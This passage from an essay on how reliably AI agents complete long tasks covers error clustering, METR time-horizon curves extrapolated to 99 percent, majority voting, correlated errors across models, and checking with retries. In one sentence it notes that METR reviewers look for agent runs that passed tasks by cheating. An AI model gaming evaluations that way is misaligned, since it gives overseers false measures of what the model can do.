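| A hundred in each affected batch | 10 | 99% |

The rule behind the table is

share of tasks spoiled = average errors per task / average errors per spoiled task

The average number of errors per task depends only on the average accuracy and the length of the task. The more these errors fall in the same tasks, the fewer tasks they spoil. Clustered errors therefore leave more tasks intact than *pⁿ* predicts, while errors spread unusually evenly across tasks leave fewer.

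For a given average accuracy, if errors tend to occur together, flawless runs are more common than the formula predicts and the bad runs are worse. In an appendix to *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues mistakenly argue that such errors make a flawless run less likely than the formula predicts.

Self-conditioning produces this kind of clustering. For example, a model might have a 0.1 percent chance of error at each step until its first error, and a 50 percent chance at each step after that. Over runs of 100 steps, its average per-step accuracy would be about 97.5 percent. Putting that average into the formula gives 8 percent flawless runs, but 90 percent of runs would be flawless.

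The formula can greatly underestimate how often an AI system completes a long task without error. In results from Willette and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 55.4 percent of items right on the longest documents, which could contain thousands of items. At that accuracy, the formula gives practically no chance of completing even 100 items without an error. Yet 41 of the 240 documents, or 17 percent, were flawless. Differences in task difficulty explain only part of this gap. Accuracy ranged from 26.2 percent on tables to 96.1 percent on arithmetic, but even at 96.1 percent, the formula predicts that just 2 percent of 100-item documents would be flawless.

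A similar mixture may explain some odd projections in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* The paper projects 42 percent success on eight-step tasks and 24 percent on 100-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 61 percent, but 0.61⁸ is only 2 percent. The projections would make sense as averages of separate calculations for each model and task. For instance, if half of the model-task pairs had perfect step accuracy and the other half had 22 percent, the mean would be 61 percent and half of all eight-step tasks would succeed.

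### Do errors cluster near 99.9 percent?

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models that rarely fail at school arithmetic. The researchers changed the names and numbers in a set of word problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The models' error rates were roughly between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, which is three to four nines of reliability.

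In several problems, a single value accounted for more than 80 percent of the failures. In one problem, half of a juggler's balls are golf balls, a certain fraction of the golf balls are blue, and the task is to find the number of blue golf balls. For gpt-oss-20b, 82 percent of the failures came when that fraction was 2/7. In one case it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had similar trouble with 35 × 43.

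The researchers counted a failure only when a majority vote over many answers to the same question was wrong. Voting removes many random slips, so the remaining errors look more concentrated than errors in single answers would. Still, they found that a model with more than three nines on a type of problem can be quite unreliable on one version of it. A user who often needed that version would see a far higher failure rate than the average.

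Newer models show the same pattern on whole tasks, though at much lower accuracy. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran eleven models eight times each on a set of auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 percent of the time. If every run had an independent 69 percent chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight runs on 5 percent of tasks. It actually did so on 44 percent, and it failed all eight on 13 percent.

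Models with similar scores can differ in this respect. Kimi K3 passed 29 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 28 percent, but Gemini passed all eight runs on 18 percent of the tasks, while Kimi did so on almost none. Gemini is therefore more like the steady agent in the earlier example, and Kimi is more like the erratic one.

Failures can also cluster by run. When Serval gave the 400-record job to the larger Qwen3-32B, 5 of 20 runs failed within the first 25 steps and 6 never failed. If the hazard rate were constant and low enough for 6 runs to finish without failing, we would expect only one or two to fail that early. Twenty runs are weak evidence, and the result passed only the less strict of Serval's two statistical corrections. If it holds up, a run that gets through its first steps without failing is more reliable than the average run.

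### Which way does the formula err?

The formula's accuracy depends heavily on how *p* is measured. A *p* measured on the first step or on short tasks tends to overestimate success on long tasks, because accuracy usually falls with length and later steps may be harder. The formula tends to underestimate success when *p* is an average over long runs, because errors cluster and many of them occur in runs that have already failed. It is most reliable when *p* is the accuracy of runs that are still free of errors, measured on the same kind of work and at the same length as the task being predicted.

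The number of steps, *n*, is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues examined tasks that other researchers had generated automatically to test agents over long horizons. They told models how many turns they could take and looked for the smallest number that was enough. Of the tasks the models could solve, 94 percent needed at most three turns. Agents often take more turns than they need, and counting the extra turns as necessary steps would make the formula too pessimistic.

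Extra steps can even help. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a limit of 200 steps on its hard tasks. The model's score rose from 44.5 percent at step 100 to 76.5 percent at step 200, and its efficiency hardly changed. In the formula, each additional step only adds a chance to fail, but here the later steps gave the agent time to finish.

The formula assumes that errors are permanent, which is too pessimistic when the environment makes an error obvious. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for AI agents, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when they overlooked details they had read early on and no error message alerted them. The formula's assumption is closer to the truth for unreported errors like these.

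Models do not reliably find such errors by themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. If that is right, the few errors left after several nines would be the ones a model is least able to fix without help.

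## How long a task can AI agents do at 99 percent reliability?

Most jobs do not divide neatly into equal steps, so it helps to measure their length in time instead. METR, the evaluation group behind the seven-month doubling time, uses the time a skilled person would need. Roughly speaking, an agent with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

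A 50 percent success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. But METR reports time horizons only at 50 and 80 percent, so any figure for 99 percent is an extrapolation. For an agent like the best one of early 2026, it falls between seven seconds and ten minutes, depending on the curve used.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's early 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. As Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR times professionals attempting the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow attempt.

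METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Human times were missing most often for the longest tasks, and METR (2026) had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, task length is the time needed by people who have about five years of relevant experience but come to each task without background knowledge. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less. The horizon refers to this human time rather than the agent's working time, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks agents complete.

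Each agent attempts every task about six times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure are (*t*/*h*)^β, so if β is 1, a task twice as long has twice the odds of failure. METR finds the values of *h* and β that best fit each agent's results, giving less weight to tasks that have many near relatives in the suite. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

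*T*ₚ = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The odds of failure are 1/4 at 80 percent reliability and 1/99 at 99 percent. How far each horizon falls below the 50 percent horizon depends on the slope, which measures how quickly those odds rise with task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope for its original task suite at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/200 of it.

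METR could use its formula to calculate a 99 percent horizon, but it declines to publish one. It says an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The estimate would also be much more sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect agent would score 99 percent.

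### Measured horizons at 50 and 80 percent

In March 2026 the leading model on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the model already passes most of the suite.

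METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's next update, came out on 20 November 2026 and describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at work that calls for judgement. For example, they designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

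The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

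Time horizons are also much longer on benchmark tasks than on real workplace tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap at 80 percent success to be 33-fold for OpenAI's internal work and 41-fold for Google's.

### Three curves for the same results

METR's logistic curve is one of several that fit the data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

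success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the *pⁿ* formula with minutes instead of steps, and the 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

The constant-hazard model has one parameter per agent, which determines the agent's horizon at every success rate. The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of it. Ord compared the 80 percent prediction with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From its 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, while METR measured 15. Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, and preferred it because it was simpler.

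Hamilton (2026) then tested whether the hazard rate really is constant by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for failures whose risk changes over time:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rate rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1, as it does for infants as they get older. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, compared with about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Better models had a lower hazard rate overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value.

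Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard rate probably does fall, with *k* clustering around 0.6. With a falling hazard rate, agents succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon, but less often on shorter ones. Because more of the risk comes early, an agent with the same 50 percent horizon needs a much shorter task to reach 99 percent reliability.

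The Weibull and logistic curves nearly coincide in the middle but diverge at the ends. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible but concludes that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain".

### A worked example

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 72 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

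Under constant hazard, the 99 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon of 12 hours divided by 69, or about 10 minutes. But the same model implies an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, over three times the measured one. The model has only one parameter, so it can't match both measurements, and fitting it to the 80 percent point instead gives a 99 percent horizon of about 3 minutes but a 50 percent horizon that is too short.

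A logistic curve gives an estimate of the 99 percent horizon. The odds of failure must rise fourfold, from 1/4 at 80 percent reliability to 1 at 50 percent, as tasks become ten times longer, so 10^β = 4 and β = 0.60. The 50 percent horizon is 12 hours, so the 99 percent horizon is 12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.60), or about 21 seconds.

For the Weibull, 0.1^*k* = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so *k* = 0.49. The 99 percent horizon is 12 hours × (1/69)^(1/0.49), or 8 seconds.

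| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, fitted at 50% | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 1 min |
| Constant hazard, fitted at 80% | 3 h 44 min | 72 min | 3 min | 19 s |
| Logistic | 12 h | 72 min | 21 s | 0.5 s |
| Weibull | 12 h | 72 min | 8 s | 0.07 s |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 12 h | 72 min | 7 s | none |

The Weibull and logistic answers differ by less than Ord's factor of twenty because both curves in the example pass through the same two points. Curves fitted to all the tasks can differ more.

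They diverge because each curve assumes a different relationship between failure rate and task length *t*. On short tasks, every curve in the table except the last is close to a power law, with the failure rate roughly proportional to *t* under constant hazard, *t*^0.60 under the logistic curve and *t*^0.49 under the Weibull. With an exponent near one half, a task must be about a hundred times shorter to cut the failure rate tenfold.

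The final column is hard to believe, since no software task lasts seven hundredths of a second. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a *k* of 0.37, the human curve puts their 99 percent horizon at six hundredths of a second, yet software engineers plainly do some longer tasks correctly 99 times in 100. The curves describe tasks from minutes to hours reasonably well, but I would not trust any of them at 99 percent reliability.

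### Why the data cannot choose

In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fit better for seven AI models and the logistic curve fit better for seven. In a March 2026 note, METR ran a stricter test on a wider range of curves. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted the results left out. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, while the Weibull and the ordinary logistic were among several that did about equally well.

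For Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and 2 in the 80 percent horizon. The spread grows as the required success rate rises, because there are fewer failures to fit the curve to. METR has about 230 tasks, and Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000, ideally independent of one another.

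Running the same tasks more often would help less than it might seem. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, while the standard model with independent runs predicts about 60 percent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It may not be reliable even on the tasks it always passed, since an agent with a 90 percent success rate would pass six runs out of six more than half the time.

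AI models also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A logistic curve gives such failures an extremely low probability, so a few of them make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. When METR edited the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Those two figures imply a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes instead of 20 seconds.

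One of METR's alternatives accounts for these failures by multiplying the logistic success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task fails once in 200 attempts. The idea came from research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. In the worked example, this ceiling shortens the 99 percent horizon from 21 seconds to 7. It also removes the 99.9 percent horizon, since no task is short enough for the agent to succeed that often. METR acknowledges that it didn't choose the 0.995 carefully, and the curve predicts new results about as well as the one without a ceiling, so the data don't settle whether an agent can reach 99.9 percent reliability on short enough tasks.

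The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors blur the difference between short and long tasks, which makes the curve look too shallow. A rough correction lowers the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises the 80 percent horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. Putting those values into the logistic formula gives a 99 percent horizon of 71 seconds, more than three times the uncorrected value.

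Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in the range where the longer estimates fall. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relation between the two and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. The 10-minute horizon that constant hazard gives in the example falls within this range. If an agent's success rate barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a tiny error in measuring it could move the 99 percent horizon from one end of the range to the other.

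Someone who needs 99 percent reliability would do better to measure it on their own tasks than to extrapolate from a 50 percent horizon. Kim and colleagues did this for school arithmetic, but measuring reliability is much harder for tasks that take an hour and have no automatic check.

### Does the hazard rate fall or rise?

Hamilton's result seems to contradict the experiments on long runs, in which models mostly became less accurate as they went on. Hamilton interprets a *k* below 1 as a sign that agents get better over time by overcoming problems. If that were right, an agent that had worked for six hours without a mistake would be safer to leave alone than one that had just started.

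But METR's curves are based only on whether each attempt passed, not on tracking agents through a task, and they compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that this comparison alone can produce a falling hazard rate if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard rate is constant within each kind.

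| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant hazard, fitted at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96.6% | 50% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 2 hours | 93.3% | 25% | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| 4 hours | 87.1% | 6.3% | 46.7% | 28.9% |
| 8 hours | 75.8% | 0.4% | 38.1% | 8.3% |
| 16 hours | 57.4% | practically 0 | 28.7% | 0.7% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than it would under a constant hazard rate. Nearly all the successes on 8-hour tasks are on easy ones, so going from 8 hours to 16 lowers the average by only a slightly larger proportion than if every task were easy. The averages alone would suggest that the hazard rate drops from 36 percent an hour at the start to about 4 percent after eight hours, although it didn't fall during any task.

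The hazard rate can appear to fall across tasks, giving a *k* below 1, even when it rises moderately within each run. For example, if the hazard rate within every task doubled each time the elapsed time grew 32-fold, and the two half-lives stayed the same, the agent would on average fail 26 percent of the time in the first hour, but only about 4 percent of the time per hour between the fourth and the eighth.

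Nobody has shown that mixing explains all of Hamilton's result. Errors in the task lengths would also lower *k*, and agents may correct some of their mistakes. The lower *k* for people than for AI models might come from better error correction, as Hamilton suggests, or partly from mixing, because METR's human results pool people of different ability. Ord noted in 2025 that such pooling makes success fall more slowly even if each person has a constant hazard rate. Whatever the cause, a *k* below 1 is no reason to expect an agent to become more dependable the longer it runs.

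### How many nines a year?

If the hazard rate is constant, each additional nine of reliability takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings of the time horizon. At seven months per doubling, that is 23 months, the figure given earlier. METR (2026) estimated a faster doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, and at that pace a nine takes about 14 months.

With a falling hazard rate, nines come more slowly. On short tasks, the failure rate shrinks as the horizon *h* grows, in proportion to 1/*h*^*k* for the Weibull and 1/*h*^β for the logistic curve. A tenfold cut then requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 10^(1/*k*) or 10^(1/β). The exponents from the worked example give the following:

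| Curve | Growth in 50% horizon per nine | Doublings per nine | Time per nine at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 times | 3.3 | 14 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.60 | 46 times | 5.5 | 24 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.49 | 108 times | 6.7 | 29 months |

All three rows rest on the assumption that the shape of the curve stays the same as models improve. In that case the 99 percent horizon doubles as often as the 50 percent one, even though it is far shorter. Some evidence supports this. The original METR study found doubling times of 212 days at 50 percent and 213 days at 80 percent, and METR expects higher thresholds to follow a similar trend. Hamilton also found that *k* does not depend on how capable a model is.

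More recent figures fit less well. The 80 percent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, while that of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth. Between those two models, the 50 percent horizon grew twelvefold, but the 80 percent horizon grew less than fivefold. The logistic formula implies that the 99 percent horizon shrank from 38 seconds to about 20, which seems implausible for a much better model. The curve for Opus 4.6 is probably too shallow because of scattered failures on easy tasks and a shortage of very long ones. METR had also changed its task suite between the two measurements.

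Equal doublings of the horizon may not be equal progress either. Tasks get only slightly harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so Nguyen and Fithian conclude that extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If there is a reliability ceiling, the failure rate on short tasks would stop falling once agents reached it, however long the 50 percent horizon became. A forecast of one more nine a year is therefore close to the optimistic end, and it relies on the curve that fits the example worst.

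### Comparing agents with people

Another measure, which doesn't require choosing a percentage, is the longest task on which an AI agent is still more reliable than a skilled person. METR usually times only people's successful attempts, which leaves most of the information about human reliability unused. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

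The Weibull curves give a rough idea of how this would work. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. With a *k* of 0.6, its curve crosses the human one at about four and a half hours, where both succeed 35 percent of the time. On half-hour tasks, GPT-5 would succeed 76 percent of the time and people 63 percent, but people would do better on tasks beyond the crossing point. By this measure, GPT-5's horizon is about twice its 50 percent horizon. However, the people were new to each project, and someone familiar with the work would be harder to beat.

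The comparison is useful to an employer choosing between a person and an agent for a job. It is a poor measure of nines, since an agent can outperform people on a task and still fail it most of the time. It also stops working as a scale once an agent is more reliable than people at every task length, because the horizon is then unlimited. For very short tasks, though, it shows how the 99 percent threshold compares with human reliability. If people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts, they have between 2 and 2.3 nines, and an agent with three nines would make far fewer mistakes than a person.

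## Can a reliable system be built from a less reliable model?

A system can be more reliable than the AI model inside it. Its designers can run the model several times on each step and take the majority answer, or check each answer and redo the bad ones. The theory of building reliable machines from unreliable parts dates from the 1950s, when computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes and relays that sometimes failed.

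The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he published in 1956, imagined a machine made of simple switches, each of which gives the wrong output with a small probability ε. In a long chain of switches, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. His remedy was to build each stage in triplicate and feed the three results into a switch that outputs whichever value at least two of them share. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting switch can fail too, so its output is wrong with probability

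η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Applying the formula repeatedly shows that if ε is below one in six, the error rate settles below 50 percent, however long the chain is. With switches that fail 1 percent of the time, it settles at 1.03 percent. If ε is one in six or more, the error rate drifts to 50 percent, so the redundancy achieves nothing.

A rigorous version that works for any circuit requires switches that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time, and each added layer roughly triples the number of switches, which von Neumann called impractical. The result also can't be more reliable than its final switch. Von Neumann avoided this limit with a different design, which carries each signal on a bundle of wires and takes the value on the majority of them. Extra switches along the way take the majority value of randomly mixed wires, which removes scattered errors before they build up. If the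 switches are good enough and the bundles thick enough, the machine can reach any number of nines.

*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) presents Evans and Schulman's proof that every circuit design has a limit on how often its components can err. For three-input switches that err equally in both directions, the limit is about 21 percent. Above that rate, no circuit built from them can reliably compute a result that depends on many inputs.

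### Majority voting

AI systems have an advantage over von Neumann's machine because ordinary software can count the votes with practically no errors. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time and we take the majority of three independent answers. The majority is wrong if exactly two answers are wrong (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) or all three are (0.01³). The total probability is 0.0298 percent, so the accuracy is 99.97 percent. With five independent answers, the majority is wrong only if at least three are, so the accuracy is about 99.999 percent.

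| Error rate of one copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.000001% |

Voting among copies of a model helps most when the model is already reliable. With three copies, voting adds 1.5 nines to a model that has two nines and 2.5 nines to a model that has three, but it hardly helps a model that is wrong 40 percent of the time. If a model is wrong more than half the time and its wrong answers agree, voting makes the results worse.

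Reliability also depends on how the votes are counted. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a supervisor who receives nine votes with a hierarchy in which three teams of three each report only their winner. If each vote has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the supervisor's majority is wrong 0.09 percent of the time and the hierarchy's result is wrong 0.23 percent of the time. The hierarchy is wrong more often because each team reports a narrow win the same way as a unanimous one.

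All these figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that 10 percent of a model's errors are common-cause errors, which every copy makes together. With a total error rate of 1 percent, all copies fail together on 0.1 percent of steps, and on the others each copy fails independently about 0.9 percent of the time. The error rate for three copies is then

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) = 0.00124

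which is an accuracy of 99.88 percent. More copies shrink only the second term, so no number of them can get past 99.9 percent.

| Copies | Step accuracy, independent errors | Success on 1,000 steps | Step accuracy, 10% of errors shared | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.004% | 99% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 74.2% | 99.88% | 28.9% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 99.90% | 36.5% |
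| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 36.8% |

If copies of a model share a fraction *b* of their errors, voting among them can cut failures by at most a factor of 1/*b*. Voting can therefore add at most one nine of reliability when the copies share a tenth of their errors, and two when they share a hundredth.

A shared problem can do harm without making every copy fail. *Selective Verification* models such a problem as an occasional bad state in which each copy has a higher error rate. If that rate is 60 percent, a majority of nine copies is wrong 73 percent of the time, so on those steps a single answer would be better than a vote.

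### How often do different models err together?

Polling models from different companies may not avoid common-cause errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both missed the same multiple-choice question. Across 71 models, on questions with three wrong options each, the pair chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

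When models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Giving weak models an equal vote may explain part of the gap. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, so even a perfect method for choosing which model to trust would have cut the best model's errors only sixfold, or by 0.8 of a nine.

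Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Different models can also make the same mistakes consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same 6 of 46 hard science questions, and the wrong answers they shared tended to recur when the researchers repeated the question. The sample is too small to show that the overlap exceeds chance, but it is a reason not to treat agreement as proof.

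These tests have error rates of around 10 percent or more, and many of the errors probably come from gaps in knowledge or tempting wrong options. Slips in carrying out a known procedure may overlap less. The best evidence near 99.9 percent accuracy is the study of school arithmetic described earlier, in which the errors that remained after a majority vote among one model's answers were concentrated on a few specific numbers.

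### Checking and retrying

A checker can recognise a wrong answer without having the right one. A program's tests, for example, can reject faulty code without containing a correct version. If a checker catches a fraction *c* of errors and the system repairs everything it catches, the error rate is multiplied by 1 − *c*. Catching 90 percent of errors adds one nine, and catching 99 percent adds two. Two checkers that each catch 90 percent also add two nines if their misses are independent.

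The amount of work a retry repeats depends on how far back the system has to go. In a 1,000-step task with 99 percent step accuracy and a checker that finds every error, a system that checks only at the end and restarts after each failure needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it checks every 100 steps and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the work's current state that it can return to), it needs about 2,700 steps on average. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, it needs about 1,100.

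Restoring a checkpoint can undo a change to a file, but not a sent email or payment. The system has to check such steps before it takes them, for example while the payment is still a draft.

False alarms become the main drawback of checking as the model improves. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of errors but also rejects 5 percent of correct steps. At 99 percent step accuracy, it raises five or six false alarms for each real error it catches, and at 99.99 percent it raises about 555. If an alarm only triggers a fresh attempt, this adds about 5 percent more work. If it stops the job to call a person, a 1,000-step task stops about 50 times on correct steps.

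False alarms can also introduce errors. If the model revises its answer after every alarm and spoils one in ten of the correct answers it revises, it adds errors on 0.5 percent of steps. Even if it repairs every real error that the checker catches, the error rate then falls from 1 percent to only 0.6 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent it would reach without the spoiled answers.

The simplest checker is the model itself, but models are poor at noticing their own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer and let the model continue. Fourteen open non-reasoning models reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often, on average, when the error appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be the user's. For Claude Sonnet 4 the gap was 41.4 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89 percent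 of the gap, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors closed 76 percent in the model trained on them.

This suggests giving the review to a fresh session, where the work appears as somebody else's, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes. But the planted errors were often easy to spot. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Even catching 10.8 percent of errors adds just 0.05 of a nine. Reasoning models may do better, since their training data contain far more examples of correction.

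Agents working in teams recover somewhat more often. *MASIF* (2026) classified local errors in multi-agent runs and found that the agent responsible corrected 20.3 percent of them and worked around another 14.3 percent. Recovering from 35 percent of errors adds about 0.2 of a nine. To gain a whole nine from checking, a system usually needs something outside the model, such as a test, a calculation or a database that rejects impossible entries.

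### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, is the most striking demonstration of voting so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of 2025 that wrote out the whole solution themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

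The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next call's prompt. No call included the earlier history, so earlier mistakes and a lengthening context could not affect it.

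For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose a vote is correct with probability *p* and, as the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

where *k* is the required lead. The model made roughly one error in 1,000 moves, so each additional vote of lead cuts the failure rate about a thousandfold and adds three nines. Over the whole puzzle, a lead of two votes would give a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent.

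Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were usually a sign of confusion, and past about 700 tokens the error rate was around 10 percent. Answers that long were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they accounted for many of the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the errors that voting handles worst.

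The system made no errors in the entire run. It settled most moves with the first three votes, but one took 18 votes. The wrong answers that the paper reproduces for that move were based on a misreading of which disk was on top of a peg. They all gave the same illegal move, but their votes were split because they wrote the resulting position in two different ways.

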